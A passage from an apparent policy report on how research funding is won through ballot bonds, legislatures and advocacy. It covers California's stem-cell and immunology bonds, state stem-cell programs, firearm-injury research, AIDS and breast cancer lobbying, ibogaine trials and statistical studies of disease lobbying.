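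Klein asked voters for another $5.5 billion through Proposition 14. State analysts expected repayment to cost about $260 million a year for 30 years, or $7.8 billion in all. As in 2004, the campaign promised that the state would pay nothing for the first five years. It raised $19.7 million, including $8.1 million from Klein, most of it in goods and services instead of cash. The opposing committee raised $1,350, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 14, Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*.

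The measure passed with 51.1 percent of the vote, 8,588,618 to 8,222,154. It would have lost if about 183,000 yes voters had voted no. Support was eight percentage points lower than in 2004, even though the opponents had almost no money.

Several newspapers that recommended a no vote argued that California no longer needed to fund research that the federal government would not. The Orange County Register called the original rationale "no longer applicable." The Sacramento Bee, which had opposed the 2004 measure, recommended a yes vote and argued that California should not lose the agency's momentum. Supporters also said that federal funding was still insecure, because Republican lawmakers had written to President Trump in September 2020 asking him to end it. This argument looks stronger now than in 2020, since NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines in January 2026.

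By 2020 the federal limit was gone, the pandemic had left California with a large deficit, and CIRM had a record for opponents to attack. The 2004 campaign could promise cures and royalties, but by 2020 the state had received about $518,000 from licensing discoveries that CIRM had funded. Jeff Sheehy, a member of CIRM's own board, did not support the new bond. We cannot tell how much of the eight-point drop each change caused. The measure still passed, so a measure can win without a federal prohibition, at least when an agency already exists and nobody pays for a campaign against it.

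### The federal cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration created a new funding gap for research advocates. In 2025 it moved to cut or freeze more than $3 billion in already approved grants and asked Congress to cut another $44 billion from scientific research. Both figures come from the Brennan Center for Justice, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Voters would decide on a $7.5-billion science bond to fund state research* (2026).

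The Trump administration suspended or canceled more than 1,000 of California's science grants, according to Zinshteyn (2026), in *Should California backfill science funding Trump cut?* The University of California's San Francisco campus alone lost 104 grants in the spring of 2025, its vice chancellor for research told Richmond Confidential (*California may ask voters to offset Trump cuts with a bond measure*, 2025). The administration also suspended $584 million in grants to UCLA over allegations of antisemitism. A federal court blocked that suspension after faculty groups sued, according to Higher Ed Dive's *California Senate passes bill that would create $12B in state research funding*.

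Courts and Congress also prevented many of the other cuts, so researchers lost less than the administration tried to take. But a grant restored after months of litigation may come too late for a laboratory to keep its staff. Nicole Garrido, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told state senators that her laboratory lost two years of work and about half a million dollars when the government ended a five-year project on industrial chemicals. The president proposed cutting another $5 billion from NIH for fiscal 2027, according to New University's *Bond sponsored by UC passes Natural Resources and Water Committee* (2026).

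Unlike Bush's stem-cell policy, these cuts affected many fields at once. Supporters of any one field could blame the federal government for a shortage of money, but usually could not point to a rule against their own work. Two California campaigns used the cuts to argue for bonds in 2026. One asked voters to fund a single field, and the other asked legislators to let voters fund science in general.

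### Proposition 38

Gary Michelson, a retired surgeon who became a billionaire by inventing medical devices, wrote Proposition 38. It lets California borrow $8.4 billion for research on the immune system and on immunotherapies, treatments that help the immune system fight disease. At least half must go to research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's disease.

The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in *Proposition 38* (2026) that repaying the bond would cost $500 million to $600 million a year for about 20 years, or about a quarter of one percent of the state's general fund budget. It also estimated that the bond would cost only about 10 percent more, after inflation, than paying for the research up front.

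Michelson's campaign resembled Klein's. The official voter guide listed the Alzheimer's Association, the ALS Association and the Michael J. Fox Foundation among its supporters, and the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 38* says the measure "could save your life and the life of someone you love." Fox had said nearly the same thing in a 2004 advertisement for stem cells. Proposition 38 was the first state ballot initiative the American Association of Immunologists had endorsed, according to AAI (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom and both major parties in the state also endorsed it.

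By October 22, supporters had raised $71.2 million and opponents $11,990, a ratio of almost 6,000 to one, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). Early accounts of the result put Michelson's contributions at $45 million, but the Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026) later put them at $68 million.

The Associated Press called the result on November 9, six days after the election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters approve Prop. 38 medical research bond measure*. With 46 percent of the votes counted, 57.05 percent were in favor, according to Pepperdine Graphic's *California Propositions* (2026). California has until December 11 to post certified results, so the final margin may differ.

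### Who gets half of the money

The ballot title told voters that half of the bond would go to "a single University of California-affiliated nonprofit medical research institute." It did not name the institute. In July, CalMatters' *Is this proposition a $4 billion giveaway to a billionaire-backed LA research* (2026) compared the eligibility rules with California's research institutes and found that very likely only one qualified, the California Institute for Immunology and Immunotherapy. Michelson co-founded it, chairs its board and has given it at least $120 million. The rules require:

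- a nonprofit founded before 2025 that mainly does immunology and immunotherapy research
- an affiliation with a University of California campus whose medical center has more than 3.5 million outpatient visits (UCLA had 4.1 million in 2025 and San Francisco, the next largest, 3.4 million)
- at least 200,000 square feet of space
- at least $250 million in philanthropic support

A UCLA spokesperson confirmed that none of the university's other nonprofit affiliates could meet the conditions. If the institute receives the whole $4.2 billion, it will get about $62 in public money for every dollar Michelson gave to the campaign. Michelson wrote a law that will probably send billions to an organization he leads, though this does not mean he will profit personally, since the institute is a nonprofit.

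The campaign's spokesperson Claudia Briggs denied that the text was tailored to this institute. She said the criteria would ensure that whoever received the money could "accelerate lifesaving research immediately." Her colleague Robin Swanson later said the institute would "very likely" qualify, but that many others could receive money too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Your last-minute guide to Proposition 38* (2026). Others could receive money even if the institute qualifies, because the other half of the bond pays for competitive grants. California's public health department will choose the institute, and it may change the criteria if none qualifies.

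Briggs's argument about readiness is hard to accept. The institute had planned to hire about 51 people between the summers of 2024 and 2025. By September 2026 it had hired three, according to CalMatters' *This institute could get $4 billion from a ballot measure*. Its building will not be finished until at least late 2028, although it has some temporary laboratory space at UCLA, and it was still about $100 million short of the construction cost. Swanson replied that the institute would get no bond money unless it was ready to begin work. The state will pay in installments, and senior officials must approve each request.

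Proposition 38 also exempts the chosen institute from the state's laws on public records, open meetings and political ethics. Briggs said those laws did not suit private organizations, and pointed out that the institute would have to publish annual reports and undergo audits. Audits can show whether the institute spent the money lawfully, but are less likely to show why its leaders chose one project over another.

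The competitive half also has a weakness, because the council that chooses recipients will choose them from among its own member organizations. Representatives of seven University of California campuses and 10 to 15 other institutions will sit on the council, which will also set priorities. CIRM's critics complained in 2004 that its board members worked for likely recipients. Proposition 38 goes further by requiring an institution to belong to the council to receive a grant.

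Robert Kaplan, a Stanford scholar and former associate director at NIH, wrote the official argument against Proposition 38. He wanted more money for biomedical research and was at first excited by the proposal, he told CBS News (*California voters pass Prop. 38, authorizing state bonds for immunology medical research*). But he thought scientists should compete for the money, and that expert review should decide how much immunology deserved compared with kidney disease or mental illness. He warned that "ballot-box science" favors the most visible diseases over the best scientific opportunities. He also objected to borrowing for research because its benefits are harder to predict than those of a highway. The League of Women Voters also opposed the measure, according to CalMatters' *Proposition 38* (2026).

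Kaplan was right to doubt the promise of "no net cost" to taxpayers. The state receives 10 percent of the revenue from discoveries made with the money. To repay $10 billion to $12 billion in principal and interest, those discoveries would have to bring in $100 billion to $120 billion. A research institute usually earns only a small share of a drug's sales. The Legislative Analyst's Office said revenue could be significant but might take decades to offset the cost.

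Voters may think immunotherapy is worth half a billion dollars a year even if this promise fails and the state never gets the money back, and they had reason to distrust federal funding. These are reasons to spend the money, but not to reserve half of it for one institute.

### SB 895

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wanted California to build its own version of the NIH. In 2025 he introduced SB 607, a bill to put a $23 billion science bond on the ballot. After it stalled, he introduced SB 895 in January 2026. The University of California, a union of its academic workers and a physicians' union sponsored the new bill. The university and the academic workers' union are often in conflict, but both would gain from the bond, because research grants also pay graduate students.

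SB 895 addressed the federal cuts more directly than Proposition 38 did. The version the Senate passed required the new state foundation to prioritize research that had lost federal funding and to choose projects through open, competitive peer review. In the voter guide, Kaplan recommended Wiener's approach over Proposition 38.

Legislators reduced the bond to $12 billion, and the Senate passed it 29 to 9. The bill then missed the June deadline for the November ballot. An Assembly committee wanted to cut the bond to $5 billion, and the bill seemed dead until legislative leaders and Newsom's office agreed on $7.5 billion in late August. The final version passed the Assembly 60 to 6 and the Senate 28 to 9. Newsom signed it on September 30, which put the measure on the March 2028 ballot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$7.5-billion mini-NIH plan goes to California voters under bill signed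 by Newsom* (2026).

Wiener said there had been concerns about adding another bond to a crowded ballot. He also called $23 billion an aspirational figure that he had always expected to come down, so the two-thirds cut partly reflects a high starting figure. The delay did more harm than the cut, because scientists who lost grants in 2025 cannot expect money from this bond until 2028 at the earliest, if voters approve it at all. Some will have moved or left research by then.

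In the legislature, the bill also faced disputes that had little to do with its merits. At an April hearing, Senator Henry Stern worried that the academic workers' union, as a sponsor, might influence how the money was distributed, and he mentioned the union's relations with Israeli researchers. An initiative's author does not have to satisfy any legislator before the public votes.

### One state, one year, two bonds

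California's two bonds, Proposition 38 and SB 895, make a better comparison than most because they came from the same state and year, and supporters of both cited the same federal cuts. Proposition 38, a narrow measure with one rich donor, reached the ballot and passed. SB 895 was broader, and it was cut by two-thirds and delayed by more than a year. Critics of Proposition 38 preferred SB 895's peer review and open choice of research subject, but these features did not get it to voters sooner.

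The route to the ballot probably made the biggest difference. Michelson could pay to collect signatures, and then nobody in Sacramento could reduce his $8.4 billion or postpone the vote. Wiener needed legislative leaders and the governor to agree on the sum and the date. Riordan objected to initiatives because voters judge one cause without weighing it against others. Legislators did weigh SB 895 against other causes, and decided that science deserved less than the bill's sponsors wanted.

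But this comparison is not a true experiment, because the bonds also differed in size, subject and recipients, and one may have affected the other. Legislators who worried about a crowded ballot knew that another research bond might be on it. SB 895 has not lost a vote, and it could still win more easily than Proposition 38 did. Its supporters will have 16 months after the 2026 election to prepare, though voters may be less willing to borrow for science a second time.

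### How the six conditions hold up

Campaigns can win without *a visible funding gap*. Texans voted for cancer research without one, and Californians approved Proposition 14 after the main federal limit had ended. A gap also doesn't guarantee a win, since New Jersey voters rejected their measure under the same federal policy that was in place when California voted in 2004. A gap may still add several points to a measure's support, and Proposition 14 would have failed with a few points less. The gap need not be specific to the field that gets the money. Supporters of Proposition 38 cited cuts to medical research in general and won money for immunology.

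Both the winning campaigns and the losing one had *identifiable beneficiaries*, so these votes cannot show how much such beneficiaries matter. In New Jersey, the opponents also had a patient, Steven McDonald, a paralyzed former police officer who said the research had produced no cures. SB 895 may be a better test in 2028, because it will pay for wildfire and climate research as well as medicine.

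A committed sponsor is the best-supported explanation for the results of the stem-cell and immunology votes. Klein won twice and Michelson once, while New Jersey's supporters had a modest donation from a governor and lost. In California, a sponsor can also pay to collect the signatures that put a measure on the ballot without the legislature's approval. Texas legislators put their measures on the ballot at no cost, so a sponsor may matter less when the field is uncontested and the state's leaders already support it.

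*Weak opposition* is harder to judge, because no research measure in California has faced a rich opponent. Votes on other kinds of measure suggest what a rich opponent could do. On the day of New Jersey's vote, Oregon rejected a cigarette tax that would have paid for children's health care, after tobacco companies spent about $12 million against it. In 2026 California's proposed tax on billionaires lost after opponents spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Both measures had obvious beneficiaries, but also identifiable people or companies who would have to pay.

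Besides postponing the cost, a bond spreads it over so many taxpayers that none of them has much reason to fund the opposition, which may be its main political advantage. Californians will pay roughly $14 each per year for Proposition 38, while Michelson's institute may receive billions. New Jersey's vote suggests that voters can object to borrowing itself, and Texas's 2025 measure did not involve borrowing. A research program funded by a tax on one industry would probably face much richer opponents than any measure in the table did.

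Having institutions ready to spend the money does not seem to decide votes. New Jersey voters rejected their measure even though the state had a stem-cell institute, research buildings on the way and an existing grant program. Proposition 38 won although its likely main recipient had three employees. Readiness matters more for what happens to the money after the vote.

### What seven votes cannot show

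Voters approved six of the seven research measures, or 86 percent, but American voters approve most measures that reach the ballot. On the day of the New Jersey and Texas votes in 2007, they passed 27 of 34 statewide measures, or 79 percent. One more defeat would have lowered the approval rate for research measures to 71 percent, so research may be no more popular on the ballot than the average measure.

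New Jersey was the only defeat, so anything unusual about the state could be the cause, including its small campaign, its debt, its low turnout and the money it was already spending. The six wins are not independent of each other either, because two came from California and three from Texas. Klein led one of the California campaigns after winning there in 2004. An advocate in Ohio or Florida could learn something from these votes, but should not expect the same odds.

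The table also leaves out most failures, because they happened before election day. California legislators blocked a billion-dollar stem-cell measure before Klein wrote his initiative, and SB 607 never reached voters. A rich sponsor who sees poor polling can quietly drop an initiative before paying for signatures, and nobody counts it as a defeat.

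## Funding won from legislatures and agencies

Governors and legislators have also funded contested research without asking voters. Several states started stem-cell programs this way in the years after Proposition 71. The programs were much smaller than California's, and most have ended.

### Stem-cell programs without a vote

Connecticut's legislature committed $100 million over ten years to stem cell research in 2005, seven months after California's vote. Most of the money came from the state's share of a national settlement with tobacco companies. Scientists in Connecticut had done very little research on human embryonic stem cells before then, according to Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states*. Because the law set out ten years of funding, supporters did not have to make the whole case again every spring.

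Supporters of state funding for stem cell research in Maryland narrowly lost in 2005 and tried again in 2006. The law that passed covered both adult and embryonic stem cells and left the amount to be set in each year's budget, starting with $15 million.

In Illinois, Governor Rod Blagojevich created a stem-cell institute by executive order in July 2005. He paid for it with $10 million from a health department budget line for research that did not mention stem cells. Opponents therefore had no bill to vote down, but the next governor had no legal obligation to continue the program. Legislators removed Blagojevich from office in 2009 over corruption charges. By 2015 the Illinois program had ended, as had New Jersey's.

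New York promised $600 million for stem cell research, the most of any state that did not hold a public vote on the funding. Its legislature created the program, called NYSTEM, in 2007. But the law, New York State's *Empire State Stem Cell Board*, allowed the program's board to make grants only "subject to annual appropriations". No institution could normally receive more than a quarter of the money, so medical schools across the state had a reason to defend the program.

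Scientists defended New York's stem cell program, NYSTEM, when the governor's budget proposed ending it in early 2021. Emmanuelle Passegué (2021), whom Columbia University had recruited from the University of California, warned in *Written testimony in support of the New York State Stem Cell Science* that New York would find it harder to attract scientists. Ten Nobel laureates, none of whom received NYSTEM money, also wrote to the governor, according to AMSNY (2022), the association of the state's medical schools. Legislators ended the program anyway that April. Kaufman (2021) reported in *In blow to health care's innovation economy, state cancels funding* that NYSTEM had already taken applications for another $50 million, enough for about 70 awards, but never made those awards.

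A year later, some laboratories had used up their grants and stopped work on treatments that were nearly ready for clinical trials, according to *Stem cell research hits inflection point* (Crain's New York Business, 2022). A 2023 bill in the New York State Senate and Assembly would have kept the board going, but the law creating it expired at the end of 2025. The state's Wadsworth Center counts 372 awards worth $396 million. Kaufman estimated the program's spending at $490 million, but the official count is safer. By that count, New York delivered about two-thirds of the money it had promised.

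Timing partly explains why New York's program ended. The pandemic had damaged the state's finances, and the main federal limit was long gone. California faced the same two problems, but its voters had approved Proposition 14 five months earlier. Klein could appeal to voters, while New York's scientists had to persuade the officials who were trying to balance the budget. Annual funding also made the program easier to end, but it doesn't fully explain the decision, since Maryland's program depends on yearly appropriations too and has outlived New York's.

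These programs also did not always pay for the research that had caused the dispute. Aaron Levine of Georgia Tech examined six states' grants up to 2009 and reported in *States now fund majority of human embryonic stem cell research* (2010) that only a relatively small part of the work was clearly ineligible for federal money. Connecticut spent 97 percent of its grants on human embryonic stem cells, but New York and New Jersey spent only 21 percent. Some of the difference may be because New York's program started later, when scientists had learned to make similar cells from adult tissue. A federal limit can help supporters win money even if most of it then goes to research that the limit never blocked.

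### Firearm research after the Dickey Amendment

In 1996 Jay Dickey, the Arkansas Republican for whom the embryo rider is named, added a sentence to the federal spending bill that barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its money "to advocate or promote gun control." The National Rifle Association lobbied for it, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*. Congress also cut $2.6 million from the CDC's budget, exactly what the agency had been spending on firearm-injury research.

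The Dickey Amendment did not prohibit research, but nobody could be sure which findings would count as promoting gun control. CDC officials had also just seen what Congress could do to their budget, so they nearly stopped funding the field. By 2011 Congress had applied similar language to NIH. The National Institute of Justice, which studies crime and was not covered, continued to fund some work.

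Supporters of the rider thought the CDC had been funding advocacy presented as science. Timothy Wheeler, who directed Doctors for Responsible Gun Ownership, made the same complaint when California considered funding the field, calling it "flawed and politically motivated advocacy research", according to California Healthline. The concern had some basis, because a funding agency can favor one side through the questions it chooses. But peer review and open data would have addressed it better than leaving a leading cause of death almost unstudied.

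California funded the first state center for firearm violence research in 2016. State Senator Lois Wolk proposed it, and the American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch was one of the bill's sponsors (Davis Vanguard, *California Approves Firearm Violence Research to Fill Gap Left by Congressional Restrictions*, 2016). Legislators approved the bill four days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, though they had been working on it for months (California Health Report, *California Funds Nation's First Firearm Research Center*, 2016). Governor Jerry Brown then sped up the funding by putting it into a bill that accompanied the state budget.

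California's budget provided $5 million over five years for a firearm violence research center at the University of California. Legislators wrote into the law that Congress had "virtually eliminated" CDC's funding for the field and left "a major gap" (University of California, *Firearm Violence Research Center Legislative Report*, 2017). The university placed the center at its Davis campus, where the emergency physician Garen Wintemute already had a research group. It opened in July 2017, about a year after the law passed, with projects on background checks, repeat injuries and domestic violence. The law required any grants to outside researchers to go through peer review modeled on NIH's. New Jersey opened its own center at Rutgers University in 2018.

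The federal money took much longer. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, President Obama directed the health agencies to resume research on gun violence. NIH funded a few studies, but Congress refused to give CDC money for it. In March 2018, after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, congressional negotiators stated in a report that the rider did not stop CDC from studying the causes of gun violence, but they still provided no money. Democrats won the House that November, and the budget for fiscal 2020 gave CDC and NIH $25 million to share, according to Marketplace's *Congress is funding gun violence research again for the first time* (2020).

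Supporters won the money without repealing the rider against promoting gun control, which is still in the fiscal 2026 law, according to the House Appropriations Committee. This probably made the deal easier, because legislators who opposed gun control could vote for the research and still point to the ban. The medical groups that lobby for the funding make a similar argument. In a letter published by AANS, the neurosurgeons' association, they told legislators that some of the groups' members are "proud firearm owners".

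The $25 million seems to have led to more than that amount of research. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports grants averaging $33.5 million a year from NIH and $16.3 million from CDC between 2020 and 2022. Its definition of the field is broad, so some of these projects might have won ordinary grants anyway. NIH may also have become more willing to spend general research money on the subject once Congress had approved it.

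The dedicated money has not grown, and House Republicans have tried to remove it. *House Republicans Defund Critical Gun Violence Prevention Programs* (2025), from the gun-control group Giffords, reports that the House bill for fiscal 2026 provided nothing. The final agreement kept CDC's $12.5 million and continued NIH's funding at its 2024 level, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's text. It also made most of CDC's listed amounts legally binding, which Congress had rarely done for such programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. This prevents an unsympathetic agency from treating the amounts as advice, but only for a year. The House bill for fiscal 2027 would again eliminate CDC's share, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Representative Mike Quigley responded with an amendment for $25 million,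 FASEB's *Washington Update* reported.

### AIDS and breast cancer

Few people objected to AIDS research itself, but many of the first American patients were gay men or people who injected drugs, and some politicians did not want to spend money on them. In 1987 Senator Jesse Helms won an amendment that barred federal AIDS education money from funding any material that promoted homosexual activity.

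AIDS patients and their friends founded the protest group ACT UP in New York in 1987. Its members blocked the entrances of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1988 and demonstrated on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1990. Some of them learned enough virology and statistics to argue with the scientists who designed drug trials, and eventually won seats on the committees that planned the trials. Most patient groups had left such decisions to doctors.

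By the mid-1990s NIH was spending more than $1 billion a year on AIDS. In 1993 Congress strengthened an office within NIH that planned AIDS research across all its institutes. For years, until 2015, NIH informally reserved about a tenth of its budget for AIDS. ACT UP's protests were not the only reason for this funding. The epidemic was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, most of them young, and Congress would have spent more on it even if nobody had protested.

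Women with breast cancer thought that the government neglected research on the disease, although the research was not prohibited. They founded the National Breast Cancer Coalition in 1991 and asked Congress for $300 million more a year. But a 1990 budget law set separate limits for military and domestic spending, so Congress could not simply move savings on weapons to NIH after the Cold War ended.

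Senator Tom Harkin, who had lost two sisters to breast cancer, first tried to change the limits on transferring military money and failed. He then noticed that the Army already had a small sum for breast cancer screening. Congress could increase that sum without a transfer because the money would count as military spending. Congress gave the Army $210 million for breast cancer research in fiscal 1993, although the Army had not asked for it.

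The Army had little experience with breast cancer research, so it asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, how to run the program. The Army then let breast cancer survivors judge grant applications alongside scientists. Congress has to add the program to the defense budget every year, and it was still doing so more than three decades later, after spending about $4 billion. Patients live in every congressional district, and few legislators want to be responsible for cutting the money. Scientists can reasonably ask why a disease should get extra money because of an accident in the budget rules, but the coalition had no other way to get most of what it wanted in one year.

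*Illnesses as Interests*, Best's study of 53 diseases, found that disease advocacy groups multiplied only after the AIDS and breast cancer movements had established a model for them. Patients organized around a single disease, raised money with ribbons and walks, and lobbied Congress for research funding. Groups for prostate and ovarian cancer won their own programs at the Defense Department in 1997.

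Even these movements have to defend the funding they won. The House bill for fiscal 2027 would cut more than $800 million from the CDC's HIV prevention and research in the United States.

### Ibogaine in Texas and Washington

Ibogaine is a psychedelic drug made from a West African shrub. Federal law puts it in the most restricted class of drugs, with LSD, and research on it in the United States almost stopped for decades. It can cause fatal heart rhythms. Some Americans, many of them veterans, travel to clinics in Mexico to take it for addiction, brain injuries or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

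The campaign for state money began in Kentucky, where Bryan Hubbard led the commission that advised on spending the state's settlements with opioid companies. He proposed using some of that money for ibogaine trials, but political opposition blocked him, according to the campaign's own account in PRWeb's *Texas Launches Largest Publicly-Funded Psychedelic Research Initiative in History* (2025). He then tried again in Texas with help from Rick Perry, a former Republican governor of the state.

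In 2025, Texas legislators approved $50 million for research on the psychedelic ibogaine, and Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill that June. Veterans had told legislators about their own treatment with the drug. Marcus Luttrell, a former Navy SEAL, said he woke up the morning after taking ibogaine with no opioid addiction, according to Texas Public Radio's *Abbott signs groundbreaking psychedelic research bill* (2025). Legislators also heard about a Stanford study of 30 veterans who had taken ibogaine in Mexico, most of whom were in the normal range afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the drug.

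*Texas Moves Forward on Ibogaine Research as Policy Assumptions Shift*, from Texas Policy Research, reported that Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick later said this testimony from wounded soldiers had convinced him and the House speaker to provide the money. Politicians have reason to say they listened to wounded soldiers. But Patrick was not an obvious ally, since he was trying to ban recreational products containing THC, the main drug in cannabis, in the same session. Katharine Neill Harris, a drug policy researcher at Rice University, offered a simpler explanation in *With Rick Perry's backing and $50 million from the state* (Simpson, 2025). She said the bill gave the public no access to ibogaine and contained nothing that could look "soft on drugs."

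To receive the state's $50 million, a company had to match it, set up an office in Texas, present a plan for FDA approval and promise the state 20 percent of future revenue. No company had qualified by March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune. The terms protected taxpayers but were demanding for a company whose drug might never reach the market. The state decided to fund the research by itself, which left the project with half the budget its sponsors had planned. UTHealth Houston and the University of Texas Medical Branch are leading the trial, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Texas is funding research into the psychedelic ibogaine. Here's what to know* (2026).

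The federal government followed within a year. On April 18, 2026, President Trump ordered the health department to spend at least $50 million on partnerships with states developing psychedelic treatments. The podcaster Joe Rogan said he had texted Trump about ibogaine and quickly received an encouraging reply. The White House's *Accelerating Medical Treatments for Serious Mental Illness* (2026) requires the money to come from the existing funds of ARPA-H, a federal agency for ambitious medical research. Congress had given ARPA-H $1.5 billion for the year, so the order redirected about 3 percent of its budget without another vote.

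In November, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced up to $4.9 million to prepare for ibogaine trials for PTSD. The money will cover work on manufacturing, dosing and trial design but not treating patients, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration will fund new research on controversial psychedelic drug ibogaine*. Sweeney (2026) reported in *Federal Government Expands Research Into Experimental PTSD and Mental Health Treatments* that the National Institute of Mental Health also offered $20 million for research on psilocybin, ketamine and other fast-acting treatments, and expects to choose the recipients in the summer of 2027. The ibogaine awards went to teams led by a drug company, so they did not provide the $50 million Trump had promised for work with the states.

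Opposition to ibogaine research was weak and unusual in that critics of the drug could still accept studying it. The Foundation for Drug Policy Solutions calls ibogaine a "drug that can kill" but says it does not oppose research on it. Someone who thinks destroying an embryo is wrong cannot make the same concession about embryonic stem cell research.

### The search for extraterrestrial signals

In October 1992, NASA began a ten-year search for radio signals from other civilizations, at an expected cost of about $100 million. Congress canceled it a year later, after Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada proposed an amendment to the agency's budget and mocked the project as a hunt for Martians.

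The search cost about $12 million a year, less than a tenth of one percent of NASA's budget. Because it was so small, few companies or districts depended on it, which made it easy to cancel. Respected scientists supported it, but it had no patients to lobby for it, and nobody could say when it would produce a result. Congress was also looking for savings to reduce the deficit, and in the month it canceled the search, it also canceled a particle accelerator in Texas that would have cost about $11 billion. The accelerator had far more jobs and money behind it, so a larger constituency might not have saved the search either.

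The SETI Institute, a California nonprofit that had worked on NASA's search, asked private donors to replace the money. Donors included the technology executives William Hewlett, David Packard, Gordon Moore and Paul Allen. NASA lent the institute its equipment, and the institute began a smaller search in Australia in 1995. By 2004 it had examined about 800 nearby stars without finding a signal. A few rich donors could cover several million dollars a year, but they would have struggled to pay for a program the size of CIRM.

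### Legislatures compared with ballots

| Route and example | Public money | Who could stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot bond: California stem cells, 2004 | $3 billion | Courts, or another statewide vote | First bonds sold after 35 months |
| Law with a fixed term: Connecticut stem cells, 2005 | $100 million over ten years | Legislature | Grants from 2006 |
| Yearly state budget: New York stem cells, 2007 | $600 million promised | Governor and legislature, every year | Ended in 2021 after $396 million in awards |
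| Yearly federal budget: firearm injuries, fiscal 2020 | $25 million a year | Congress, every year | Still funded in fiscal 2026 |
| Single state appropriation: Texas ibogaine, 2025 | $50 million | Legislature, until the money is spent | No company qualified, so the state continued alone |
| Governor's order: Illinois stem cells, 2005 | $10 million at first | Any later governor | Ended by 2015 |

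Legislators can act quickly once they agree. Texas passed its ibogaine bill in one session. Illinois awarded its first grants in the spring of 2006, about when CIRM did, although Californians had voted to fund CIRM eight months before Blagojevich signed his order. When legislators disagree, advocates may have no way to hurry them. Supporters of firearm research waited 24 years for Congress and could not bypass it, because there is no national ballot initiative.

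The programs that state legislatures funded in these cases were small. New York promised a fifth as much as Proposition 71 provided and delivered about an eighth as much. California's legislature gave firearm research $1 million a year. By contrast, once AIDS research had a place in NIH's federal budget, it received more in three years than Proposition 71 provided in total.

CIRM's bond protected it from yearly politics only until the money ran out. The Army's breast cancer program has lasted longer than CIRM, though it has never had more than a year's money guaranteed. Its supporters come back every year, and Congress almost always passes the defense bill that funds it. New York's scientists also came back, bringing Nobel laureates, but lost. The number of voters who care about the result probably matters more than the prestige of the people asking.

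Funding research through the yearly budget leaves it open to cuts, but it also lets legislators reconsider whether the research is still needed. New York's legislators could do this for stem-cell research after the federal limit had ended and the pandemic had created other needs, while California's could not. Whether someone prefers New York's arrangement or California's will depend on whether they think the research was still worth funding. The House's repeated attempts to eliminate firearm research are harder to defend on these grounds, because firearm deaths have not fallen enough to make the research unnecessary.

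These campaigns also needed less money than the ones in California. Hubbard and Perry had to persuade a few legislative leaders, and Harkin needed a line in the Army's budget. The campaigns still needed someone to keep trying after a first defeat, as Hubbard did after Kentucky and Maryland's supporters did after 2005. Known cases probably make persistence look more effective than it is, because few people record the advocates who returned to a legislature every year and got nothing.

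## Statistical studies of lobbying and research budgets

Statistical studies can follow a whole set of diseases or universities, including those that failed to win money and those for which nobody lobbied, which most case histories leave out. Several find that research funding tends to rise after lobbying does, but it is much harder to show that the lobbying caused the increase.

### How researchers estimate what lobbying adds

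Suppose a disease with a large patient group gets more research money than a disease without one. The group may have won the money. Or the disease may kill more people, which would explain both the group and the money. Researchers therefore build a panel, a table with a row for each disease in each year, and look at whether a disease gains money after its own lobbying increases. A typical equation is

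F(d,t) = a(d) + y(t) + β × L(d,t−1) + γ × M(d,t−1) + e(d,t)

- F(d,t) is the research money for disease d in year t.
- a(d) is a constant for each disease. It covers whatever stays the same over the years, such as a disease having its own NIH institute.
- y(t) is a constant for each year. It covers changes common to all diseases, such as a larger NIH budget.
- L(d,t−1) is spending on lobbying for the disease in the previous year, and β is the extra research money that goes with each extra dollar of it.
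- M(d,t−1) is the number of deaths in the previous year, and γ is the extra money that goes with each extra death.
- e(d,t) is the error, meaning everything the equation leaves out.

A regression finds the constants, β and γ that make the squared errors as small as possible across all the rows. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying, year 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
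| Lobbying, year 2 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Deaths, year 1 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Deaths, year 2 | 2,500 | 8,000 |
| Research money, year 2 | $20 million | $50 million |
| Research money, year 3 | $29 million | $54 million |

Disease A's research budget rose by $9 million after its advocates spent an extra $200,000 on lobbying, a gain of $45 per extra dollar spent. Disease B's budget rose by $4 million with no extra lobbying or deaths, so $4 million of A's gain was probably due to a trend common to both. If data on other diseases show that each extra death is associated with $2,000 more in funding, A's 500 extra deaths account for another $1 million. That leaves $4 million, or $20 per extra dollar of lobbying. B's larger budget doesn't affect this estimate, because the method compares each disease's funding with its own past funding.

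The answer would still be wrong if something else affected only disease A in year 2. Suppose scientists had just found the gene responsible. The discovery might have led patients to lobby harder, because a treatment was in sight, and also brought NIH better applications. The whole $4 million would then look like the result of lobbying, even if the lobbying had achieved nothing.

### What disease advocates gained

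Rachel Kahn Best's 2012 article *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. According to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*, she combined data on NIH and Defense Department spending, deaths, nonprofits' tax records and the congressional hearings at which advocates testified. Diseases with strong organizations received millions of dollars more than the others over the period.

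On average, each $1,000 of lobbying was associated with $25,000 more in research money the following year. The journalist Virginia Hughes reported this figure in an article quoted in The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013), but warned that nobody could separate cause from effect.

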